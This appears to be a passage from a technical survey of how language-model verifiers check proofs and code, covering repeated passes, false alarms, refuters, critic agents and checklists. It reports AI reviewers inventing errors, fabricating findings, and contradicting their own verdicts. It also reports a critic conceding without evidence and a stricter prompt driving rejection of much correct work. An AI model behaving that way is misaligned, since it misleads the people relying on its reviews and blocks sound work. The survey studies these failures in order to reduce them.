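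Despite the name, neither prompt tells the model to assume that the proof is wrong. The whole-proof prompt asks it to verify the solution and lists five things to check, including whether each calculation is right and whether each theorem's conditions hold. Both prompts tell the model to accept work with only minor, easily fixed flaws. The pessimism comes entirely from the rule for combining verdicts, so these experiments test repeated checking and provide little evidence about the effect of telling a model something like "this contains errors".

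Huang and colleagues tested mainly on IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. They counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. A single check by GPT-5-mini caught about two thirds of the faulty proofs. Across models and benchmarks, the share of faulty proofs caught varied a lot while the share of correct proofs accepted varied little, so the researchers regard finding errors as the main bottleneck. With the progressive variant, most models caught more faulty proofs but accepted slightly fewer correct ones. Both effects were larger for weaker models.

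The overall score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the acceptance rate for correct proofs.

| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 whole-proof checks | 0.87 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B, one check | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B, 12 whole-proof checks | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
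| Qwen3-30B, progressive | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

If these scores come from the same benchmark, a detection rate of two thirds and a score of 0.78 imply that GPT-5-mini accepted about 94% of correct proofs. A harmonic mean of 0.87 requires both rates to be at least 77%, so the 12 checks must have caught at least 77% of the faulty proofs. The progressive variant came close to that score, or exceeded it in Qwen's case, at a fifth to a quarter of the cost. It saves the most when many proofs are faulty, because it drops them early.

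A third benchmark in the study, QiuZhen-Bench, deserves less weight because GPT-5 labelled its proofs as right or wrong using progressive verification, the method under test. A good score therefore partly measures agreement with that method.

### The arithmetic of repeated passes

Suppose that a proof contains one error and each pass finds it with probability 0.3. If the passes are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.17, so at least one finds it with probability 0.83. A majority vote requires three or more of the five to find it, and the probability of that is

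10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16.

A majority vote helps only with errors that a single pass finds more than half the time, and it is worse than a single pass for errors found less often. If half of all errors are easy, with a 0.9 probability of being caught per pass, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.3, one pass catches 60% of them on average. A majority of five passes catches 99% of the easy errors and 16% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Counting an error if any of the five passes finds it catches 92%. This fits Huang and colleagues' observation that majority voting barely changed performance, however many checks they ran.

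False alarms also accumulate under the one-error rule. If each pass wrongly rejects a correct proof with probability 0.03, the probability that at least one of five passes does so is 1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.14. A majority vote would cut this probability to about 0.0003, so voting is a good way to remove random false alarms if the missed errors are acceptable. In a batch of 100 proofs with 20 faulty ones, a single pass catches 6 faulty proofs and wrongly rejects 2 or 3 correct ones, for a precision of 71%. Five passes under the one-error rule catch about 17 and wrongly reject about 11, which lowers precision to 60%.

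Repeated passes do more than lower the threshold for flagging an error. Signal-detection sensitivity rises from 1.36 with one pass to 2.04 with five, provided the passes are independent, so that each one adds evidence.

When one model checks the same proof several times, the checks are unlikely to be independent, because the model will probably overlook the same errors again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when repeated judgments of an item are independent and 1 when they are always identical. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much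 information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Their model of correlated judgments, the beta-binomial, gives each item its own probability. Applied to errors, it keeps the average chance of detection at 0.3 but lets some errors be nearly always visible and others nearly always invisible. With average detection *m* and correlation *ρ*, let *s* = (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *b* = (1 − *m*)*s*. The chance that all five passes miss is the product of (*b* + *i*)/(*s* + *i*) for *i* from 0 to 4. For a correlation of 0.5 this is

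0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.925 × 0.94 = 0.47,

and the chance of at least one detection drops from 0.83 to 0.53. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Zhang and Martinez's range.

| Outcome of five passes | Independent | Correlation 0.50 | Correlation 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one finds the error | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| A majority finds the error | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| At least one false alarm | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

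At the highest correlation, five passes add little benefit or harm over one. A majority vote then gives almost the same answer as a single pass, which is another possible reason why Huang and colleagues saw so little change from voting. The correlations come from models with at most 32 billion parameters doing an easier job than checking proofs, so the table shows the direction of the effect but can't predict its size for a current model. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), newer models had to point to locations in images, and a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the first call's errors.

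Voting can still be useful for choosing between proofs. Lin and colleagues had two models each produce a proof for 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, then collected eight critiques of the first model's proof. They submitted that proof if it was judged correct in at least five critiques, and the other model's proof otherwise. An automated grader marked 71.0% of the submitted proofs correct, compared with 54.0% and 55.0% for the two models separately. Wrongly rejecting a proof does less harm here than when there is only one, because the replacement may also be correct.

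### Repeated passes on harder proofs

Barkallah and colleagues independently tested the one-error rule and found that its benefit varies with the material. On Hard2Verify, a set of AI-written proofs for competition problems, eight passes by GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the faulty steps. On 100 real mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight passes missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several supposed errors per paper that matched none the authors had disclosed. Some of those may be real, since authors don't announce every mistake.

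Their hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs for research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. This time the prompt was fully adversarial. It told GPT-5.5 to check that every object was well defined, look up cited results and try to find counterexamples. One pass found 54% of the errors with a precision of 76%, and further passes added almost nothing. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 proofs, but so little improvement is what you would expect if the passes were strongly correlated.

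Changing the form of the proof helped more. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as a set of small modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and then checked each module separately. One round found 66% of the errors at a precision of 77%, and more rounds raised detection to 71%. In the olympiad example, the rewriting puts the early result about *d* and −*d* beside the later step that overstates it, so the verifier can compare the two. Using a different model for one of the passes also makes them less alike. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the same model and one by another together found more planted errors than two by the same model.

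### When an apparent false alarm is a real error

Some proofs labeled "correct" may be wrong, so the arithmetic above may count valid rejections as verifier mistakes. Huang and colleagues read a sample of proofs from IMO-GradingBench that human graders had given full marks but pessimistic verification had rejected. They sorted the verifier's objections into critical errors the graders had missed, minor flaws, and nonsense. The first version of their paper gives these counts.

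| Verifier | Critical | Minor | Nonsense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |

In the ICML version, 18 of 20 objections from Qwen3-30B were nonsense. GPT-5, following the same rule, mostly raised objections worth reading. A designer who sees only a rising false rejection rate can't tell whether the verifier's objections are useful or nonsense.

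Huang and colleagues conclude that their scores understate what strong verifiers can do. That seems right for the critical errors but more doubtful for the minor flaws. The verifier's instructions were to accept proofs whose only flaws were minor, so those nine rejections by GPT-5 were mistakes. The researchers also judged their own method, and they reviewed only the cases that counted against it. They didn't review the detections, which included any faulty proof that the verifier rejected for a nonsensical reason. Given Qwen's record, there may have been many such rejections.

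These false alarms matter more when a system acts on them. Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite its proofs until a verifier accepted them. On the six problems of the 2025 olympiad, its total rose from 13 marks out of 42 without verification to 17 with 12 whole-proof checks and 22 with the progressive variant. Its mark on one problem fell from 6 to 4 with either method, which could be chance, but on a separate set of contest problems the researchers saw the process turn correct solutions into wrong ones.

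### Faults between sections

Splitting work into pieces focuses the verifier's attention on each piece but hides errors in how the pieces fit together. Suppose the shop has another function that reads a customer's request and passes the amount to `refund` in dollars. For a $600 request it passes 600, which `refund` treats as 600 cents, and the customer gets $6. Each function looks right by itself, so only a verifier that reads both and compares their units can find the error.

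Lin and colleagues list similar faults in long proofs. A section may rely on an earlier result without meeting its conditions, a symbol may change meaning, the sections together may leave out a case, or the last section may prove something other than what the problem asked. Their system checks each section as it is written, then has a separate verifier read the whole assembled proof against the original problem. They prompt the verifier to keep reading even if it finds a fatal gap early. They also give it the earlier reviews so it can check whether a claim that a falsifier attacked reappears in the final text as if it were settled.

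Several such verifiers read the whole proof, and a further step merges their reports and removes duplicates. One concrete, fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, no matter how many other verifiers approve it. This is close to the rule in pessimistic verification, but it also requires the objection to be specific. Each defect must come with a location, and for a fault between sections, the report identifies both the section that supplies the result and the one that misuses it.

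The argument for this final reading of the whole document relies more on reasoning than on measurement. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3% of the theoretical computer science problems when asked directly and 54.0% inside the full system, but the system also explores strategies, writes many drafts and uses far more computation. Lin and colleagues don't report a run without the final reading. The modules of Barkallah and colleagues are a partial alternative. Each check includes the premises and conclusions of the results that a module uses, so checking a single module can reveal some faults between sections, provided that the rewriting is faithful to the original. For the research problems, they still added a separate check that the theorem in the proof matched the one required by the problem.

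## Why does error-hunting raise false alarms, and can they be filtered out?

Any error a verifier reports in sound work is a false alarm. Jin and Chen measured how often models raise false alarms when checking code. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models judged every solution against the task's description without running the code. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain any rejection and then fix the code.

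The table gives the share of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected, with the share of buggy ones it accepted in brackets.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% (2.4%) | 58.5% (0%) | 73.2% (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% (2.4%) | 34.1% (1.2%) | 36.0% (0.6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% (8.5%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 34.1% (5.5%) |
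| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% (6.7%) | 31.1% (14.6%) | 48.8% (4.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% (17.1%) | 86.6% (6.7%) | 84.1% (6.1%) |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 of the 164 correct solutions instead of 43, and caught four more bugs. Half the code in this test was buggy, and at that rate the trade-off is worthwhile only if a missed bug does about 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. If one solution in twenty were buggy, a missed bug would have to do over 360 times as much harm.

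Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed much less on HumanEval, but on MBPP it rejected 58.5% of correct solutions even with the shortest prompt. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, since Jin and Chen concede that a reference solution can reflect one of several valid readings of a task. Asking for an explanation doesn't always make a model stricter. When the prompt asked for one, Mistral's model rejected fewer correct solutions and accepted more buggy ones.

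Jin and Chen think that the longer prompts bias models towards finding fault. Their view is supported by the order of those prompts, which both put the verdict before the explanation. A model writes its answer from start to finish, so unless it reasons privately beforehand, the explanation can't have informed the verdict. The request for an explanation and a repair presumably changed GPT-4o's verdicts by implying that there was something to fix. A prompt that put the analysis first might produce different results. Jin and Chen didn't test one, though they cite earlier work in which analysing before judging beat a simple prompt.

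GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, but newer models show a similar tendency on mathematical proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models three different grading prompts for olympiad-level proofs. With the strictest prompt, which demands a step-by-step check, most models missed almost no faulty proofs but rejected many correct ones. The prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and its acceptance rate for correct proofs, by about 27 points. If its detection rate didn't fall, its acceptance rate must have dropped by about 55 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier checking one step at a time misses the proof's wider structure, which can resolve an apparent local inconsistency.

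Gupta and Joshi conclude that verifiers based on language models tend to accept too much. In one test they cite, a model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. An exception they cite, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Whether a verifier rejects too many right answers therefore depends on the model and the material as well as the instruction, and a designer can't assume that it will.

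### The reasons models invent

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason given in each explanation. Four reasons account for 87% of them. The last column gives a hypothetical example of each reason for the refund function.

| Reason | Share | Possible complaint about the refund function |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 48.2% | The approval check doesn't work properly (with no input that shows it) |
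| Added requirement | 14.1% | The function should refuse refunds after 30 days |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | A refund of exactly the amount paid should fail |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | Every refund needs a manager's approval |

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so most of the rejections predicted a failure that never happens.

The boundary complaints come from a habit of questioning limits, which is sensible because programmers often get them wrong. In the refund function, `>= 50000` is wrong but `amount_cents > order.refundable_cents` is correct. Running the code at each limit would show the difference, but the models in this experiment couldn't run it.

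Sometimes the models gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o did this 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini and the two open models mostly did the reverse, accepting code while pointing out defects in it. Checking that the explanation matches the verdict is therefore an easy first filter, although it will catch only a small share of false alarms.

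### When the author acts on a false alarm

False alarms waste reading time, and they can do further harm if a system revises its work in response. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Each reviewer then judged the same 100 solutions, accepting or rejecting each one, and Gemini revised its answer once after a rejection.

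| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 52 |

As the reviewer of its own work, Gemini caught the most errors, but the gain from 52 to 58 wasn't statistically significant. The gain with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was significant. That model had a higher threshold for rejection (a criterion of about 0.96, against −0.33 for self-review) and seems to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a sensitivity of about 2.2, against 1.5). The estimate for gpt-oss-20b is rough because it rests on a single false rejection.

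Self-review did little damage only because Gemini kept its correct answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. In the other three cases, it switched to a wrong answer. For one geometry problem, it had correctly counted 17 circles, but the reviewer used a theorem about triangles to argue that the number must be smaller, and Gemini changed its answer to 7. If it had given up its correct answer in all 18 cases, it would have finished with 43 right, fewer than with no review.

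Tanveer presents the experiment as a pilot, and the difference between 58 and 64 could be chance. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of a long solution, which may have led them to complain about missing steps. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. As Tanveer notes, this can only have lowered the model's measured detection rate, but it may also have hidden some false rejections. All the reviewers worked from the same prompt, so the contrast comes from the choice of reviewer, which means an adversarial instruction isn't the only source of false alarms.

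### Looking again

In one experiment with a recent model, asking for a second search added more false alarms than real findings. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review produced 9.3 findings on average, of which 2.6 identified planted errors, 1.4 repeated another finding and 5.2 were false.

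In one version of a second round, the reviewer questioned a model playing the author, read its answers and looked for new errors. This found 0.37 more real errors per artifact, but also raised 3.24 more false alarms. Excluding repeats, about one in ten of the new findings was correct, compared with one in three in the first round. An early version of the prompt also asked the reviewer to check the author's answers, and the reviewer began criticising the conversation instead of the artifact.

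Song blames "false positive pressure", meaning that once the reviewer has found the easy errors, it fabricates others because it still has to report something. But a fresh reviewer that saw only the artifact, and so couldn't know that the easy errors had already been found, added even more false findings (4.47 per artifact), which counts against this explanation. A simpler explanation is that two reviews find many of the same real errors but invent different false ones, so the false ones accumulate faster. Song's scoring is also harsh, because it counts any real error beyond the planted ones as false.

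### Are the invented errors serious?

Results from peer review are more encouraging. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine learning papers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted the flaws that each review claimed, checked them against the paper, and classed them as critical, such as a faulty method or proof, or minor, such as a typo. About 3.6% of the flaws reported by one system, Reviewer2, were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another, CycleReviewer. Every invented flaw was minor. Reviewer2 also found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviewers found 31%.

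Readers could trust the serious objections and skim the rest if this held generally, but there is reason for doubt because one model judged both whether a flaw was real and how serious it was. It could easily mislabel a convincing but false objection to a paper's method as a real critical flaw, while labelling a feeble one as invented and minor. Human experts agreed with the model about whether a flaw was real 78.2% of the time, so such mistakes could be common. Phan and colleagues also built their list of real flaws from the reviews, which favours systems that report many flaws.

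Code and numerical answers can be checked more reliably, and the invented errors in them were often serious. Models rejected correct functions over claims of faulty logic, and the objection about the circles would have been fatal if true. The studies may differ in how easily someone can expose a false objection rather than in how often models invent one.

### Precision when errors are rare

Precision falls as errors become rarer, so a filter has the most false alarms to remove when most of the work is sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 artifacts are faulty and that an adversarial verifier catches 45 of them. If it also rejects 190 (20%) of the 950 sound ones, only 19% of its 235 rejections are correct. Someone who checks every rejection will spend about four fifths of the effort on sound work.

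The example next adds a filter that removes 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the true findings. The last column adds a second filter of the same quality, assuming its mistakes are independent of the first filter's.

| | No filter | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| True findings | 45 | 40.5 | 36.5 |
| False alarms | 190 | 38 | 7.6 |
| Precision | 19% | 52% | 83% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 81% | 73% |

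A filter multiplies the odds that a finding is right by

share of true findings kept / share of false alarms kept,

which here is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The odds rise from 45 to 190, or 0.24, to 1.07. A filter that discarded findings at random would keep equal shares of both, and precision wouldn't change however many it removed. The number of findings that a filter discards is therefore no measure of its quality.

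Naik and colleagues used voting to filter out false alarms. They had a coding agent write prompts for finding errors in proofs. Using twelve of these prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of 140 errors that GPT-5 mini had marked. With only the strictest prompt, called Extreme Skeptic, it found 108. But single prompts also led it to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The final verifier combined twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. Rejecting a proof therefore takes five objections, whereas pessimistic verification needs only one.

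The combination reduced both missed errors and false rejections. On one benchmark, it raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. When Huang and colleagues used voting with a single repeated prompt, performance barely changed. Different prompts probably worked better because they are less likely to produce the same mistakes.

### Refuters

A refuter examines objections rather than just counting them, as voting does. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. After other agents proposed a possible vulnerability, it had to pass four stages.

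1. One agent argues that the vulnerability is real and two try to refute it. The refuters see the claim but not the argument for it, so that the advocate's framing can't sway them. The candidate survives only if neither refuter produces a refutation grounded in the code and the advocate makes a plausible case.
2. Two advocates and three refuters repeat the contest. Some know the history of the case and others see only the claim.
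3. An agent tests the claim by running the software.
4. A model from a different family criticises what is left.

This process discarded about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. On two targets where the protocol had stopped changing before the work began, it discarded 25 of 30. Outsiders have confirmed some of the surviving findings. Four received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and maintainers merged eight other security fixes.

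Nobody measured how many of the 135 discarded candidates were real defects. Suppose that all 36 survivors were real. If 5% of the discarded candidates were real too, the process lost 7 of 43 real defects, or 16%. If 20% were real, it lost 27 of 63, or 43%. The published figures are compatible with either rate. An expert could narrow the range by re-examining a random 30 of the discarded candidates. If none were real, the share of real defects among the rest would probably be below 10%.

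At least one flaw that the refuters rejected was real. They unanimously rejected an integer overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, assigned to explore different input dimensions, found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it. A human then overrode the refuters, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-41254.

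Refuters can also let a false finding through. More than 80 agents, ten of them dedicated reviewers, endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw would have let an attacker learn about the secret by sending altered messages and comparing the software's responses. A fresh agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which produced identical responses. All the earlier agents had relied on the same wrong assumption about what a successful decryption step produces.

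Unanimity added little in either case. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent judges. A refuter that shares the first verifier's assumptions may also accept an invented error, and running one test is then more useful than collecting dozens more opinions.

### A critic that gives in

*Adversarial Review* pairs a reviewer with a critic that checks the reviewer's findings and looks for missed bugs. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They exchange messages for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged, and a third agent edits the code once they agree.

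The arrangement solved 87% of 105 programming problems, compared with 77% for a single reviewer. But when the pair reviewed 100 real pull requests, it did worse than a single reviewer, with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.457 compared with 0.495. Both systems were scored against comments from human reviewers, so a valid comment that no human had made counted against them.

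*Adversarial Review* attributes the poor result to "false consensus", meaning that the two agents converge without evidence. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic agreed with everything and added a speculation of its own, and a judge model marked three of the five final comments as fabricated. In another, the critic raised a real bug, and the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code. The critic gave in, and the bug was left out of the review. A critic that agrees too readily can therefore keep false findings as well as lose real ones.

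The remedy was to require the critic to agree, disagree and cite code that contradicts the finding, or raise a concern that it can't support with code. If the critic raises such a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug, and drop the finding if the code refutes it. With these rules and an instruction to ground every finding in concrete evidence, F1 rose to 0.533, above the 0.503 that two independent reviewers achieved.

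The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the rule was based on failures from the same 100 pull requests used for the final score. The rule also doesn't protect against a critic that approves weak findings. When the critic agrees, the reviewer keeps every finding unchanged, so the only protection is the general instruction about evidence.

A separate experiment, in which agents repaired real software, shows how an unsupported concern can lead to a failed repair. The reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a certain function separately. The critic didn't flag this as outside the task, and the third agent rewrote the code to allow for it. The repair failed the hidden tests, while a shorter one written without review passed.

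### Running the proposed fix

When a verifier rejects code and proposes a correction, a filter can compare the original with the correction. Jin and Chen built one that runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on further tests that GPT-4o generates from the specification.

| Original | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the code, because the fix was unnecessary |
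| Passes | Fails | Accepts the code, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Returns to the benchmark's tests, lets the model judge again up to twice, and otherwise keeps the rejection |

With the filter, the average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The models missed only slightly more bugs. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 1.8% of the buggy HumanEval solutions with the filter and none without it.

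Few users could expect such good results, because the filter relied partly on the benchmark's own tests. Those tests largely define what counts as correct, so a team that had them could run them on the code and wouldn't need a verifier. Without them, the filter would depend on the generated tests, which probably caused many of the remaining false rejections, since correct solutions should pass the benchmark's tests.

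The comparison is still useful without an answer key because it turns a vague complaint into a specific question. Suppose a verifier of the refund function proposes changing `>=` to `>`. The two versions differ only at 50,000 cents, and the specification shows which is right. If the verifier also complains that 50000 should be 500, a simple test shows that the complaint is false, because the change would require approval for a $6 refund.

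The missing log is harder to handle. A fix that adds the log makes the same payments as the original, so if the tests check only payments, the filter will reject the fix as unnecessary and discard a real finding. The ownership check has the same problem unless some test uses a requester who doesn't own the order. A filter based on tests can't detect what the tests don't cover, so it can be worst at keeping the findings that tests alone would have missed.

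### What a finding should carry

The reasons verifiers invent suggest what evidence to require from them. Requiring a verifier to quote the rule it thinks the code breaks will make it harder to add or misread requirements. If it must also name an input, with the actual and required results, it will be harder to falsely allege faulty logic or a boundary error. Jin and Chen recommend both kinds of evidence but didn't test them. The closest test is of the evidence rule in *Adversarial Review*, which improved the reviews without adding agents.

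The evidence has to suit the error, since not every error has a faulty line or a failing input.

| Finding | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| Wrong value (approval at exactly $500) | The line, the rule, and an input with the actual and required results |
| Omission (no log) | The rule, and the routes through the code where the missing step belongs |
| Broken invariant (no ownership check) | Who could cause harm and by what steps, ideally with a working exploit |
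| False step in a proof | A counterexample, or the condition that a cited theorem needs and the proof doesn't meet |

Good evidence of a failure matters more than the right name for its cause. When the models in Jin and Chen's experiment correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations described the symptom accurately over 90% of the time but matched the labelled type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. In one example, a loop that counts digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty condition and gave inputs on which the code failed, so a programmer could have fixed the loop from its explanation. The explanation still counted as a misdiagnosis because it classified the bug as missing logic, while the label was a wrong value.

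Even a test that appears to confirm a finding needs checking. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a test program that seemed to show a library leaking secret data, but the program had detected its own calculation. Someone should therefore confirm that a test fails on the original version for the stated reason and passes on a corrected one.

A finding with this kind of evidence can reasonably trigger a repair, which should then go through the tests again. A finding without it shouldn't trigger an automatic edit, given what happened to Gemini's correct answers, but it shouldn't be deleted either. Jin and Chen suggest separating possible risks from confirmed violations. The possible clash between two simultaneous refund requests is a possible risk, and a verifier that strictly required a failing input would discard it. The verifier should instead report it as unconfirmed and name the code that would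 settle the question, in this case the code that updates `refundable_cents`.

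## What does a checklist add, and where does it fail?

A checklist sets the verifier's questions before the verifier reads the work. Someone splits the standard into items, the verifier answers each one with evidence, and a rule combines the answers into a verdict or a score.

A checklist verifier needs evidence for a "yes" as much as for a "no", because a wrong "yes" tells readers that a fault is absent, and they are unlikely to look there again. An adversarial verifier has to support only its objections. If the checklist asks whether the code prevents refunds from exceeding the amount paid, good evidence for a "yes" is the line that compares `amount_cents` with `order.refundable_cents`.

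The model can receive all the checklist items together or one at a time. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) describes a software library that supports both arrangements and includes ten published methods for writing and scoring checklists. Making a separate call for each item costs more, but it prevents one answer from influencing the next.

### Combining the answers

The illustrative checklist for the refund function has one item for each of the specification's three rules. The right answers are "no" for the approval rule, "no" for the log and "yes" for the limit on the amount.

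The simplest score in Zhou and Tan's library is the pass rate, the share of items answered "yes", which is 1/3 here. If some items matter more than others, each can have a weight *w* between 0 and 100, and the score becomes

weighted score = (sum of the weights of items answered "yes") / (sum of all the weights).

Suppose the shop gives the limit on the amount a weight of 100, the approval rule 30 and the log 20. The function scores 100/150, or 0.67. If the programmer corrects the approval rule but forgets the log, the score rises to 130/150, or 0.87, and the function would pass if the pass mark were 0.8. If every item must pass, the verifier rejects the function until the programmer adds the log.

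Averaging scores lets good features make up for bad ones. That is reasonable for an essay, where a strong argument can outweigh a dull opening, but a well-enforced refund limit doesn't make up for a missing log.

Under the all-must-pass rule, one wrong "no" rejects sound work. If the verifier wrongly answers "no" to 3% of items, and these errors are independent, a list of three items rejects 9% of sound functions and a list of 20 rejects 46%. Pessimistic verification applies the same one-error rule to repeated checks. For a long list, it makes sense to let only the essential items block acceptance and to pass the other failures to a reader.

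A checklist's result can depend heavily on whether the scoring rule counts the items passed or requires every item to pass. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a benchmark called ANCHOR, which tests whether coding agents respect the constraints they receive. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every item. These figures are compatible, since five independent items that each pass 70.1% of the time will all pass about 17% of the time.

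Duplicate items distort an average too. If three items cover the approval rule in different words, the rule counts three times. Zhou and Tan's library includes a step that merges items with the same meaning.

A designer also has to decide how to handle a "cannot tell" answer. Skipping an item that doesn't apply is harmless. But if the verifier can't answer an item because it hasn't seen the relevant code, skipping it gives the same score as leaving it off the checklist. An unanswered essential item should therefore block acceptance until someone finds the answer.

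Neither rule helps catch the missing ownership check, because the checklist was drawn from the specification and has no question about who owns the order. Once the programmer has corrected the approval rule and added the log, all three answers are "yes". The function then scores 100% under any weights and passes the all-must-pass rule.

### Where the items come from

Zhou and Tan sort the published methods for generating checklists into five kinds. The last column of the table shows each kind applied to the refund function.

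| Method | Source of the items | When it would produce an ownership item |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The task's instructions, sometimes with a reference answer | The instructions or the reference answer include an ownership check |
| Contrastive | Better and worse responses to the same task | A better response checks ownership and a worse one doesn't |
| Inductive | Past feedback or reviews | Someone has reported a refund that went to a stranger |
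| Deductive | Aspects of quality that an expert has defined | The expert names access control as an aspect |
| Interactive | People and models thinking aloud as they evaluate | One of them wonders who is asking for the money |

The direct and contrastive methods produce a new list for every task. The others produce one list for a whole collection of work, which takes less work to inspect by hand but can't include the details of any one task.

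Past defects are a promising source of checklist items because they show what has already gone wrong. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* describes a method called the Quality Playbook, which found a bug in Gson, a widely used Java library from Google. The method's requirements for handling null values came from problems that Gson's users had reported, and each requirement included its purpose. For example, a requirement to check for duplicate keys would include the reason that users rely on Gson to reject ambiguous input so that they don't silently accept corrupted data.

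A checklist item that states a purpose can cover cases that nobody listed. "Refunds return money to the person who paid" is a better item than any of the three for the refund function, because a verifier has to find out who receives the money to check it properly. The specification doesn't state this purpose, but the shop's owner could have supplied it in a sentence.

A reference answer makes a checklist item easy to check, provided the reference is right. In a study of checklists, one method produced an item requiring the answer 4*x* + 5 for the task of differentiating 2*x*² + 5*x*. Even a weak verifier can apply that item. But if the model that wrote the list had got the derivative wrong, the verifier would reject every correct answer.

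Models can also propose items by reading the work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python modules, infers properties their functions should have, and writes tests that generate many inputs in search of a counterexample. The agent uses documentation as well as code, which matters because a model that inferred its items from the refund function alone might well propose "requires approval from $500 upwards", and the faulty code would pass.

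Zhou and Tan checked whether scores from the lists matched people's preferences. They took 100 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. GPT-5 mini wrote a list for each task, and GPT-5 used it to score both responses. With direct lists, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10. With contrastive lists, it scored higher in 70 and lower in 16. The remaining pairs were ties.

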